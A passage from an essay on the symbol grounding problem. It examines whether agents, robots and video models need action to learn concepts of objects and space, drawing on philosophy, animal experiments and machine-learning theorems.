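In *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), Taddeo and Floridi offered a solution of their own. The first meanings, on this account, are internal states that an agent enters when it acts. Their example is a robot called FOTOC, which moves around a laboratory and contains two "machines". Machine 1 deals with the surroundings, and each interaction e puts it in an internal state S:

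S = f(e)

Machine 2 has no contact with the surroundings. It receives the state, pairs it with an arbitrary symbol and stores the pair:

Sym = g(S) = g(f(e))

If FOTOC turns left by 15 degrees and later by 30, Machine 1 may enter the same state both times because its hardware does not register the difference. Machine 2 is coarser still and may treat left and right turns alike, in which case its symbol stands for turning in general. Taddeo and Floridi argue that nobody has built meaning into the robot, since the pairing of states with symbols is mechanical. The robot does not need a purpose either, because even a turn made by mistake supplies the symbol's meaning.

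FOTOC also has to use the same symbol whenever a state recurs. Taddeo and Floridi explain this with Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between things that are active together, so that the most frequent pairing gradually becomes the strongest. They explain the origin of the rule by simulated evolution. Agents live in separate niches and compete for the energy there, and some niches favour agents that form stable pairings. There is no central ranking of the whole population, so Taddeo and Floridi conclude that the agents acquire the rule without outside supervision.

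This is hard to reconcile with their earlier verdict on CLARION, whose designer had also appealed to evolution. They objected then that a programmer chooses the environment and the fitness formula. Local selection removes the central ranking, but somebody must still design the simulated world and decide which niches provide energy for stable pairings.

FOTOC also has more of its sorting built in than some naive agents do. Its hardware determines which turns count as alike, whereas the toy agent with two motors had to discover which motor settings put its sensors in the same place. If hardwired sorting satisfies the condition, a general tendency to look for matching readings should too.

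Another difficulty is that FOTOC's symbols cannot misrepresent anything. A symbol stands for whatever produces the relevant state in Machine 2, so the robot cannot apply it to the wrong action. It is also unclear what the robot gains from having the symbols. Taddeo and Floridi describe a later stage at which agents exchange symbols while feeding and hiding from predators, and an agent that responds wrongly is less likely to survive. At that stage the symbols have a use and can be wrong. But Taddeo and Floridi insist that the symbols are grounded before communication starts, so the later stage cannot supply the use and the possibility of error that are missing when the symbols are first grounded.

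### Whether any learner could pass

In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) argues that nothing, including FOTOC, can meet the condition. If the robot has no goals, nothing it does counts as success or failure, and its behaviour has no more meaning than a sunflower's turning towards the sun. If it has goals, it has the kind of built-in standard that Taddeo and Floridi objected to in other proposals. But Müller doesn't think having goals is enough for meaning, because he thinks plants and single-celled organisms have goals but no semantics.

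Learning raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent has to group two of the readings 2, 3 and 8. It could pair 2 with 3 because they are close, or 2 with 8 because both are even. Nothing in the readings makes one pairing correct, so the agent needs some bias to choose. Taddeo and Floridi accept that data never determine how they should be categorised. If they also count every built-in bias as a semantic resource, they rule out all learners in advance, including humans.

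They partly answer this when discussing Kismet, where they say it is correct to assume an innate predisposition for language in humans, but not in an artificial agent whose understanding needs explaining. On this reading, the condition limits what counts as an explanation but does not limit what a learner can start with. A child born with a concept of objects would still have the concept, but being born with it would not explain how it came to be about objects. This restriction is sensible, and it allows designers to build in a great deal, provided nobody presents what was built in as the agent's discovery.

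### What infants and chicks start with

Animals may well start with more than naive agents do. According to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, human infants begin with a few specialised systems, including one for objects. This system leads them to expect that an object will hold together, follow a continuous path and affect other objects only by touching them. A proto-object comes close to meeting the first expectation, although its parts need not touch. Expecting continuous paths would have misled the agent in Laflaquière and Hemion's simulations, where objects jumped to random positions.

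Infants are usually months old when psychologists test such expectations, so they have had plenty of time to learn. Newborn chicks make better subjects because they can see and walk soon after hatching, which lets researchers control nearly everything they see. Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen. The chicks saw it from a limited range of angles but could recognise it from new ones.

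Early success with little experience, like the chicks', is weak evidence for innate knowledge of objects. Wood and colleagues trained neural networks on simulated views from such chambers, and the networks also learned to recognise the object from new angles. The training encouraged the networks to represent images close together in time as similar. This bias suits a world that changes slowly, and it contains no description of an object. The result does not show that chicks learn in the same way.

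Laflaquière and colleagues think that natural selection has probably given people some prior knowledge of space. They point out that roboticists would still have to identify that knowledge before building it into a robot.

Inherited knowledge also reveals an ambiguity in the condition. A chick hatches with knowledge it has inherited, which seems to breach clause (a), yet nobody who understood the meaning of that knowledge put it there. Müller observes that the condition seems to exclude the development of meaning over generations, which he considers one of the real questions. Taddeo and Floridi themselves list evolution among the things a solution will need, which is consistent only if they are banning taking the products of evolution for granted, not the products themselves.

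### Where a bias becomes a meaning

A built-in bias affects what an agent can learn from its experience, whereas a built-in meaning would give it part of the answer whatever it experienced. One could test for the difference by changing what the agent senses and seeing whether the structure it ends up with changes too.

The arm simulation fails the test because its map would be the same with the eye switched off. The drive to predict passes. For example, the number of groups Le Hir and colleagues' agent found depended on whether the bodies moved separately or together. The high-contrast filter also passes. Laflaquière and Hemion expect that a different filter would change which readings the agent stores, but the readings from an object would still form a group.

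In the object experiments, the agent is built to know that a command always produces the same displacement. This knowledge doesn't tell the agent which objects exist, so it is only a bias as far as objects are concerned. But it does give the agent part of the structure of space, and no experience could lead the agent to revise it. The assumption can therefore be harmless in a study of objects, but in a study of space it presupposes part of what has to be explained.

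The procedure for finding groups is the hardest to classify. Laflaquière and Hemion say that their grouping step mainly helps people see the result, because the transition probabilities already contain the knowledge the agent needs. But then nothing inside the agent stands for one body as opposed to another, and the researchers divide its experience into objects. Le Hir and colleagues make the grouping part of the agent's own processing, although its predictions still come from the table of transitions. Their agent has something that corresponds to each body, but only because its designers programmed it to look for sets of states with strong links inside and weak links between them, which is close to a definition of an object. The agent's experience determines how many such sets there are and which states belong to each.

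## Whether the agent has to act

Le Hir and colleagues' agent needed a record of its movements to find the two bodies, but other learners might manage by watching alone.

The claim that concepts of objects and space depend on action can mean that an agent must act to learn them, to have them or to apply them. For example, perhaps nobody could learn the concept of heaviness without ever having lifted anything. But a person who learns it and later becomes paralysed still has it, and can still think that pianos are heavy. They can also apply it to a new object by reading a scale, although anyone who judges weight by feel has to lift. Evidence about how a concept is learned therefore doesn't settle what it takes to have or apply it.

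### What still images leave open

Suppose a learner receives a large pile of still images in no particular order, each showing one dot. The dot's horizontal position x and vertical position y vary independently, and both follow the same bell curve. The learner could describe each image by x and y, but it could equally well use

u = (x + y) / √2 and v = (x − y) / √2

Both descriptions give every image its own pair of numbers, and u and v, like x and y, are independent and follow the same bell curve, so the images give no reason to prefer x and y. But if the dot slides one unit to the right, u and v both change by about 0.7.

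Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. Whenever two or more independently varying factors generate the data, infinitely many alternative descriptions fit the images perfectly while mixing every factor into every number. A learner needs some built-in bias to prefer one of them. They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. Random starting values and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not pick out the good models without labels.

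Rotating a pair of coordinates does no harm to a map of positions, and it would not change Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's distance score. Mixing position with colour is worse, because moving an object would then change every number that describes it, including any that should represent its colour.

The theorem assumes that the learner sees separate samples and has no bias towards any description, so it does not show that the learner needs to act. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit, and that known relations between video frames can help.

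In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) make a more direct case that the agent has to act. They want a representation to capture how transformations change the world, so that a step to the right always changes the representation in the corresponding way. They imagine an agent that can change its own colour. In one world, repeating a command turns it from red to green to blue and back to red. In another, the same command cycles through the colours in reverse. Both worlds can produce the same still images, so the agent cannot learn from the images alone what the command does.

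Their simulation contained a disc on a plane with joined edges, so when the disc left on the right, it came back on the left. A network trained on still images recovered the disc's two coordinates, but its encoding did not show that the right edge adjoins the left. A second network learned this from examples that each contained an image, an action and the next image.

Their proof compares unordered images with transitions labelled by action, but does not consider ordered video. If the colour only advances, a short video is enough to tell the two worlds apart. If the agent can also reverse the command, any colour can follow any other in both worlds, so a learner has to know which command came before each change. Even then, the learner does not have to act, because it could use a recording of another agent's images and commands.

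### Working out the commands from video

Roboticists would like to do without recorded commands because unlabelled video is far more plentiful. One method uses two networks. The first assigns a code to the change between two successive frames. The second predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code.

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proved that a version of this method can recover the true actions, apart from their names, under several conditions. The number of actions must be finite, and different actions must always have different effects. The situations in which the actor takes a given action must form one connected range, or the code for "left" in some situations could be the code for "right" in others. For any two actions, there must also be situations in which the actor sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. If the actor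 always did the same thing in the same situation, the present frame would be enough to predict the next one, and the code could be empty.

Lachapelle also assumes that the next frame depends only on the present frame and the action. This rules out the case Poincaré cared about, where the world also changes by itself. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) analysed that case in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* and showed that the codes then pick up changes unrelated to the action, such as background movement. Training with some true action labels reduces the problem. An agent that acts has such labels from the start, because it has a record of its own commands.

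### The paired kittens

The best-known evidence that animals must act to learn comes from an experiment Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while harnessed in pairs to a carousel. In each pair, an active kitten walked and pulled a passive one, which could not walk, past equivalent views. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the kittens spent three hours a day like this for eight weeks. Held and Hein then put them on a visual cliff, which has a shallow step on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens distinguished the two sides, but the passive ones showed no sign of doing so.

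A follow-up experiment made it less likely that the passive kittens were merely inhibited. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. It later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other.

Other laboratories had trouble replicating the carousel result. One team suspected that passive kittens paid less attention to their surroundings. It gave some kittens toy cars to watch and let others drive a cart by lifting their heads. Both groups discriminated depth on the cliff, although they had not walked through the scene. Kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention failed to discriminate depth.

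Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, point out that all these kittens could move their heads and eyes, so none was a purely passive observer. They also report the objection that the carried kittens may have seen the drop but not learned how to move their legs in response. The result with one eye at a time doesn't rule this out, since kittens might have to learn to link sight to leg movements separately for each eye.

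A virtual-reality version with mice has a different weakness. One mouse's walking controlled the display and trackball of both, and the researchers concluded that the visual cortex needs a link between movement and visual feedback to develop normally. But the passive mouse could still move its legs, so it experienced a scrambled relation between movement and vision, which may be more harmful than having none.

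Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three roles that action might have in learning: it might merely help, be a necessary cause, or be part of what learning consists in. Results from the kittens that watched toy cars suggest that walking merely helps. No version of the experiment tested an animal that could not move at all.

### People who move and people who are moved

Held also studied adults wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side. In one experiment, they marked the apparent corners of a square before and after looking at their own hand through the prism. They learned to correct for the shift if they had moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter had moved it or if it had stayed still. Others later found adaptation with passive movement too, and some found it with no movement at all. These adults already had a concept of space, however, and only had to recalibrate it.

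Studies of sensory substitution, in which a device turns one kind of signal into another, such as distance into vibration, have the same limitation. People consistently do better with these devices when the signals depend on their own movements. But the comparison group usually receives signals unrelated to its members' movements, so it loses the regularities as well as control over the signals.

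Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate the effects of active and passive movement. They seated 35 pairs of people on opposite sides of a box, each holding a device that vibrated according to the distance of an object. Both devices sat on one sliding bar. One person moved the bar while the other let their hand move with it, and both judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 centimetres wide, was wider. The researchers found no evidence that the active partners did better. Several participants said they had used strategies that did not involve perceiving space, which weakens the test.

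If the result holds up, the relation between movement and sensation matters more than who causes the movement. Terekhov and O'Regan's agent would fit this pattern, because it could in principle build the same tables of paired signals if someone else moved its sensor.

Infants seem to notice the effects of their own movements. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (Spisak, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which a ribbon ties one of an infant's limbs to a mobile above the crib. Within a minute, infants aged five to six months begin to move that limb more than the others. They are also more active than infants whose mobile moves roughly as often but independently of them. The effect is harder to demonstrate than early studies suggested. It shows that infants are sensitive to relations between their movements and the results,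 but not that they need these relations to acquire a concept of space.

People born with severe paralysis would provide a stronger but imperfect test, because most can move their eyes and other people carry or wheel them about. If they understand space normally, then learning about space does not require walking or reaching, but it might still require some movement.

### Learning by watching

Video models offer a cleaner comparison because they send no commands. Meta's V-JEPA learns by predicting a code for hidden parts of a video from the visible parts. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested it with a method from infant research. The model receives two nearly identical videos, one of which shows an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. It passes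 if its prediction error is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys test, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, while untrained networks stayed near chance. A version trained on only 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on every property in IntPhys. The researchers concluded that this kind of understanding does not require innate core knowledge. But V-JEPA scored close to chance on events where objects interact, such as collisions, and the researchers suggested that an agent might have to handle objects to learn about these interactions.

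A harder test, IntPhys 2, has more realistic scenes, some of them filmed with a moving camera. People score 96% on it. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, found that V-JEPA 2, a successor trained on far more video, scored 52%. A V-JEPA model that they trained on 472 hours of video from three young children's head cameras scored 50%. Su and colleagues suggest adding data about the child's movements.

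Scores also depend on how researchers extract an answer. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports V-JEPA 2 scores on IntPhys 2 ranging from 41% to 78%, depending on the type of classifier applied to its codes.

Prediction error may not measure physical understanding. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, showed V-JEPA 2 a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopping at platform height or continuing to fall. The model's average error reflected the type of motion rather than whether the motion was possible. The error was higher when the sphere stopped, whether or not there was a platform to stop it.

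*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2 still predicts an object after it is hidden. The researchers hid a moving ball and checked whether the model's prediction for the hidden region was closer to the code for a scene with the ball or for one without it. Within 0.3 seconds it was closer to the scene without the ball, although this version of the model scored 84% on IntPhys. When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the scene, as in the model's original training, the prediction stayed closer to the scene with the ball for 1.1 seconds.

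The researchers then trained the model's predictor for 3,000 more steps on simulated scenes in which a ball enters a box. The proportion of test scenes in which its prediction favoured the ball still being in the box rose from 5% to 100%. Further training on observation alone, without action, had corrected the model's failure to represent the hidden ball. The poor results of current video models are therefore weak evidence that learning requires action.

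Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, got better results from children's head-camera video with a different method. Their model, BabyZWM, learned from 868 hours of video. It was given one complete frame and a tenth of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it had to take how things looked from the first frame and infer from the few visible patches how the camera and the objects had moved.

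To find an object, the researchers' program shifts one small patch of the image and checks which other parts the model predicts will move with it. BabyZWM found objects about as well as several systems trained on human labels. On a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates things, BabyZWM scored close to 100% in most categories, while V-JEPA 2 trained on the same children's video did not. Aw and colleagues did not test whether BabyZWM represents hidden objects.

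BabyZWM learned without acting, but the program that finds objects uses an imaginary action. Aw and colleagues treat shifting a patch as a substitute for pushing something. They regard the programs that do this as a small innate part of the system, so a critic could object that the designers supplied the idea that an object is whatever moves together.

### What the camera contributes

A child wearing a head camera moves it and chooses where to look, so the video contains the effects of those actions and choices even though the model never receives the child's motor commands. The cooking and repair tutorials on which V-JEPA trained also reflect somebody's choices about what to film. Success on such footage shows that the learner does not have to act itself, but its learning may still depend on the actions of the people who made the footage.

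Moving footage may contain much of what Poincaré's argument needs. A ball's image shrinks both when the ball moves away and when the camera backs away from it, but in the second case the image of everything around the ball changes too. A model that learns to predict both cases could learn how an object's movement relates to the viewpoint's movement without ever cancelling a change itself.

A model that only watches would not know which changes it could produce itself. From the image alone, it cannot tell whether a child walked or was carried. Methods that infer actions from video have a related difficulty. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that the action codes they infer can include camera and background motion and still reproduce the clip. A model that only watches might therefore learn how things are arranged and how they move, but not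 Poincaré's distinction between changes it can cancel and changes it can't.

### Whether perceiving consists in mastery

O'Regan and Noë's theory is about perception as well as learning. If perceiving a bottle consists in exercising mastery of how movement would change sensation, a creature without that mastery could not perceive the bottle, no matter how it had learned.

The philosopher Ned Block objected that the evidence shows at most that movement is a cause of perceptual experience, not that experience partly consists of movement. Perception also depends on the brain's blood supply without consisting of it. Jesse Prinz similarly argued that experiments on adaptation and sensory substitution do not support the stronger claim. Pierre Jacob cited evidence that the brain has partly separate visual systems for recognising things and for guiding action. A patient known as D.F. could post a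 card through a slot but could not report the slot's orientation, which suggests that being able to use vision to guide action is not enough for ordinary visual experience.

Paralysed people can see, which seems to be a simple counterexample to Noë's theory. He answered in *Action in Perception* (2004) that they can usually move their eyes and head, and that they still understand how movement would change what they see. His theory requires this understanding, but it doesn't require the person to be moving at the time. He can answer Jacob in the same way, because knowing how a slot's appearance would change is different from being able to post a card through it.

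These replies make the theory easier to defend but weaken its support for the claim that an agent must act. An agent could acquire the relevant understanding from recordings of another agent's movements, as Ivashkov and colleagues' models did on a small scale. It could also keep that understanding after its motors failed. The theory still implies that V-JEPA lacks this understanding, because V-JEPA has no representation of its own movements and so cannot predict their effects.

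Whether an agent must act to apply a concept depends on what its sensors can reach. Hay and colleagues' agents had to climb over one object to check for another, but a camera above the scene could have shown both at once.

### Grounding without a body

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without a physical body. It defines embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as consistent, causal links between symbols and things outside the symbols. It argues that intelligence requires motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience, and that a digital agent could have all four. Its hypothetical example is a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn money, using the results to improve its methods.

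Ma and Narayanan hold that an agent learns about causes by acting and observing the results, so they do not claim that watching is enough. They drop only the requirement of a physical body and keep the loop between perception and action. Their standard for grounding is also looser than Taddeo and Floridi's. For example, they count human ratings of a model's answers as a source of grounding, whereas Taddeo and Floridi would object that people who already understand the answers are supplying the meaning.

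Most of the naive agents exist only in simulation, so they have no body in Ma and Narayanan's sense. But their simulated bodies affect what they learn, as the tray agent's treatment of orientation showed.

An agent on the internet could also apply Poincaré's test. If a link takes it to a new page, it can go back and restore the earlier one. But the changes it can cancel this way would form a network of pages, which need not have three dimensions or contain rigid objects. Ma and Narayanan accept that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, although they think enough images and sound could provide it in principle. They reply that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That may be true of intelligence in general, but concepts of objects and space are a large part of physical intuition.

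## What the invariants leave undetermined

An agent that applied Poincaré's test to web pages would probably learn a structure unlike space. A more troubling case is an agent that learns the same structure as an agent in space, but from something other than space. Terekhov and O'Regan describe one that lives among musical notes.

### A hair cell among notes

The agent's only sense organ is a hair cell, which vibrates in response to sound. The agent can't move around, and its surroundings consist of a continuous note or chord. The cell vibrates most strongly when its natural frequency matches that of a note being played. The agent can change the natural frequency by making the cell stiffer or looser where it is attached. It receives one signal for how strongly the cell vibrates and another for how stiff the cell is.

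The agent scans a chord by running through its range of stiffness and recording the strength of the vibration at each setting. When the chord changes, the agent scans again and pairs the settings that gave equal readings in the two scans, as the agent on a line did with its muscle signals. Terekhov and O'Regan assume that transposing a chord (playing it higher or lower with the same intervals) shifts the pattern of readings without changing its shape. The pairs then depend only on the size of the transposition, so the agent can use the same ones for single notes and for chords.

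Suppose the cell behaves like a weight on a spring, whose natural frequency is proportional to the square root of its stiffness. Settings of 1, 4, 16 and 64 might then tune it to 110, 220, 440 and 880 hertz. When a chord goes up an octave, all its frequencies double, and the reading the agent used to get at setting 1 now comes at setting 4. The full set of pairs is

1→4, 4→16, 16→64

A second agent slides a light sensor along a line, and its muscle signal happens to be 1, 4, 16 and 64 at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3. When the scene shifts by one position, this agent gets the same three pairs. If the brightness readings also happen to match the vibration readings, the two agents receive identical numbers.

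| | Agent on a line | Agent among notes |
|---|---|---|
| What it adjusts | Position of a light sensor | Stiffness of a hair cell |
| What it senses | Brightness | Strength of vibration |
| Displacement | Shift of the scene | Transposition of a chord |
| Unchanging medium | The line | The musical scale |
| Relative position | Distance and direction | Interval |

Terekhov and O'Regan suggest that a piece of music would be something like a silent film for this agent, with objects that appear, move around and disappear.

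A single note would produce some false matches, because the cell can respond equally strongly when tuned a little too low or too high. Hearing the same transposition from a different note would show which matches were false.

### The conditions for a notion of space

Terekhov and O'Regan use the two agents to work out what a world must be like for an agent to develop such a notion. There must be some variable x on which both of the agent's signals depend:

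s = σ_e(x) and p = π(x)

Here s is the sensory reading in environment e, and p is the proprioceptive signal. The agent must be able to change x, and each value of p must correspond to only one value of x.

The environment must also change, often enough, in ways that amount to a transformation T of x:

σ_e′(x) = σ_e(T(x))

The same transformations must apply to every environment and form a group. Other kinds of change can occur, but the agent will not class them as displacements.

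For the agent on a line, x is position and T shifts it, while for the agent among notes, x is frequency and T multiplies it by a constant. After a chord goes up an octave, the reading at each frequency is the one the agent used to get at half that frequency. Transpositions form a group, as displacements do. They must also happen often, so Terekhov and O'Regan imagine the agent listening to a piano exercise in which chords repeatedly move up and down the keyboard. Ordinary music would be harder to learn from, because one note often moves while the others stay the same, and the agent can't cancel that change by retuning the cell.

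The agent on a line can also hop to a new place, which the agent among notes cannot do. The conditions do not require hopping, because changes in the environment are enough. An equivalent would also be easy to supply, since adding weight to the hair cell would lower its natural frequency at every stiffness and so move the agent's whole range of hearing down the scale.

Neither condition mentions physical space. Terekhov and O'Regan conclude that space does not have to exist for an agent to develop a notion of it, a claim they also made in an earlier version of the paper, *Space as an invention of biological organisms* (2013). They also suggest that there may be no physical space at all, and that our impression of it may be a gross oversimplification. The example of the notes shows that having a notion of space does not prove that space exists, but it gives little reason to believe that space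 doesn't exist. Something in the world must still have the structure the agent learns. The agent among notes can develop its notion only because frequency varies along a line.

When Terekhov and O'Regan call this agent's notion of space false, they assume that it is about physical space rather than pitch. The agent's signals don't determine which it is about. An engineer could replace the hair cell with the matching light sensor, and the agent would carry on as before. This raises the question of what makes the other agent's concept a concept of space.

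### Newman's objection to Russell

Bertrand Russell faced a similar difficulty about human knowledge. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he argued that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. In one example, which also involved pitch, he argued that we can infer that the causes of the notes we hear form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves.

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, the mathematician Max Newman (1928) argued that knowledge of this kind amounts to almost nothing. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members so that two members of one are related exactly when their partners in the other are. For example, suppose that in a group of four people, A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A, and no other pairs know each other. The group has the same structure as four dots on a circle with lines between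 neighbours.

Given any four things, such as a key, a stamp, a coin and a shoe, we can define a relation that holds only between the key and the stamp, the stamp and the coin, the coin and the shoe, and the shoe and the key. Under this relation, the four things form a ring. The statement "some relation arranges these things in a ring" is therefore true of any four things, and the same goes for any other structure that four things could have. If all we know about the world is that some relation gives it a certain structure, we know only how many things it contains.

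Requiring the relation to be real, and not just a list of pairs, still allows trivial relations. Newman gave the example of four events called a, α, β and γ. The relation "has a name from a different alphabet" is not just a list, and it links a to each of the other three, but it is trivial. To require an important relation instead, we need a way to tell which relations are important. Russell had none, because on his theory we know nothing about these relations except which things they hold between.

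Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, part of which Demopoulos and Friedman reprint in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. He wrote that his claim that we know only structure was "either false or trivial", and that he had never really meant it. He had always assumed that perceptions and unperceived events could be in contact in space and time, and that this contact was a relation we can perceive.

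Later defenders of structural knowledge have tried to restrict the relations that count. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested counting only natural or causally significant ones. Demopoulos objected that a theory can also make significant claims about relations that are not natural. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, argues that the result depends on how we read Russell. We know a great deal if we know how the actual relations between things are arranged, even without knowing which things they are, but little more than how many things there are if we know only that some relations fit our theory.

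The agents are closer to Lutz's second case. When an agent records that settings 1 and 4 gave the same reading before and after a change, it records the result of a comparison it has made, not just that some relation or other holds between them, and that result could have been different. Newman's objection applies when we try to get from this record to the world outside. Any large enough collection has the same structure as the agent's table under some relation, so we can't work out what the table is about from the fact that something outside shares its structure.

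Newman's objection also differs from the problem of choosing between places and pitches because, as Demopoulos and Friedman point out, it arises even after we have decided which things we are talking about. Even if we know that the agent's states concern places, countless relations between places have the structure of a line, and most of them are scrambled versions of the real order. An agent can rule out most of these relations by acting, because its commands take it from one particular place to another.

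### How much an agent's actions determine

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Space as an Interventional Invariant*, proved a theorem about how much of a space a learner can recover when it knows the effects of its actions. They were looking for a definition of space that would work for cities and robots as well as for perception. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The space is connected and compact (a circle or the surface of a ball qualifies, but an endless line does not), and every action moves its points continuously and reversibly.
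- The agent's senses respond continuously, and no two points give the same readings in all of them.
- Each action changes the readings of each sense according to a fixed rule.
- For any two points, there is some course of action that would lead to different expectations about future readings.

The agent converts its readings into codes. The codes must vary continuously with the readings and contain everything the agent needs for its predictions, and each action must have a fixed effect on them. Under these assumptions, the codes have the same topology as the space, so neighbouring points in the space have neighbouring codes.

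The theorem also limits how many ways there are to assign the codes to points. Suppose two assignments use the same codes, and each action has the same effect on the codes in both. Then the relabelling r that turns one assignment into the other must satisfy

r(g(x)) = g(r(x)) for every action g and every point x

Relabelling a point and then acting must lead to the same place as acting and then relabelling. Such a relabelling commutes with the actions, and the set of all such relabellings is the centraliser.

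### A ring of four places

A ring of four places (North, East, South and West) shows what this condition does. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to relabel the places. The agent has one command, "step clockwise". The table shows the test for three of these relabellings, starting from North.

| Relabelling | Relabel, then step | Step, then relabel | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the whole ring one place clockwise | North → East → South | North → East → South | Yes |
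| Swap East and West | North → North → East | North → East → West | No |
| Swap North and East | North → East → South | North → East → North | No |

Turning the ring also passes the test from the other three places. Only four of the 24 relabellings pass, and all of them are turns. If North becomes South, for example, then East, which is one step on from North, has to become West, which is one step on from South. The other two places follow in the same way, so North's new label determines the rest, and there are only four labels it can take.

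The number of relabellings that survive depends on what the agent can do.

| Available actions | Relabellings that commute |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Jump to the opposite place | 8 |
| Step clockwise | 4 |
| Step clockwise, or flip the ring so that East and West change places | 2 |

With no actions, every relabelling survives, as in the impossibility result for still images. Yang and colleagues accept that their theorem is then empty.

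The theorem requires a connected space, so it covers a smooth circle on which the agent can turn by any angle but does not strictly cover this ring of four separate places. On the circle, the only relabellings that commute with all the turns are the turns themselves, so the agent's only choice in assigning codes is the starting point. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that if exactly one action leads from any point to any other, the theorem leaves open only the choice of an origin and a frame of reference.

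### What the theorem does not give

This result is limited because it compares only assignments in which the actions affect the codes in the same way. An agent on the ring could number the places 0, 2, 1, 3 instead of 0, 1, 2, 3 and predict just as well, as long as it also changed its record of what a step does to each number. On a smooth circle, it could likewise space its codes unevenly. The theorem therefore guarantees that the agent gets the neighbours right, but not the distances.

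Yang and colleagues define distance separately, as the least effort needed to get from one place to another. Someone has to specify how much effort each action takes, and distance can depend on the direction of travel, since walking uphill takes more effort than walking down.

The theorem also doesn't show that an agent would learn suitable codes. Yang and colleagues assume that each action has a fixed effect on the codes. In practice, a designer would have to encourage this during training and then check how closely the assumption holds.

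The theorem also does not separate space from everything else. It assumes that the readings depend only on the point x, but when the lights around a naive agent move, the readings at the same place change. To satisfy the assumptions, x would have to include the arrangement of the lights as well as the agent's position. The theorem would then be about all possible states of this small world, and the agent would still need something like Poincaré's test to tell which differences between those states are spatial.

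None of these methods can recover absolute size. If every length in the toy agent's world doubled, including the distances its motors move its sensors, and every light became four times as bright, all the readings would stay the same, because each light's effect falls with the square of its distance. Laflaquière and colleagues make a similar point about their arm, which has no access to the true scale or orientation of its map. They add that the arm does not need them, because they make no difference to what it can do.

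The agent on the ring also can't tell whether it is moving clockwise or anticlockwise. The theorem rules out a mirror image of the ring as long as the command "step clockwise" keeps its effect. But if the ring were mirrored and the command moved the agent anticlockwise, the agent would get the same readings in the same order.

Finally, the theorem does not identify the physical quantity that the agent has learned about. The notes C, E flat, F sharp and A are equally spaced, and going up by the same interval from A leads back to C, an octave higher. For an agent that can't distinguish notes an octave apart, these four notes form a ring and "go up one interval" works like "step clockwise", so the same four relabellings remain possible.

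### Letting the cause decide

One reply is that an agent's states are about whatever normally causes them. On this view, the agent on a line represents positions and the agent among notes represents pitches, even if their internal states are identical.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, defends a view of this kind for human perception. He asks whether everything could always have been the mirror image of how it appears, or twice as big, or stretched in one direction. For the first question, he imagines a mirror image of Earth where people wear devices from birth that swap left and right in their senses and movements. A tree on their right gives them the experience that a tree on our left gives us. Chalmers thinks neither group is under an illusion, because the same experience represents right for them and left for us. He gives similar answers about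 size and shape. On this view, an agent in a world twice the size would not be wrong about distances, because its states would represent the larger distances.

Russell replied in a similar way when he appealed to contact between perceptions and the rest of the world. Demopoulos and Friedman object that he never explained how, on his theory of knowledge, we could know about this contact. The agents don't have this problem, because a state can have a cause that the agent knows nothing about. But then only an outside observer can use the cause to tell what the agent's states are about. If the engineer swapped the hair cell for a light sensor, the states would eventually come to represent positions instead of pitches, and the agent couldn't find out.

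The reply also requires a theory of reference to select one cause from many, because the agent's readings depend on the piano string, the air and the cell as well as on the pitch.

### More senses and more actions

Another way to separate space from pitch is to give the agent more senses. Yang and colleagues point out that turning the head changes what we see, the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other, and our sense of posture, all at once. Transposing a chord changes what we hear but not what we see. An agent with eyes and ears could therefore discover that some displacements affect several senses together and others affect only one.

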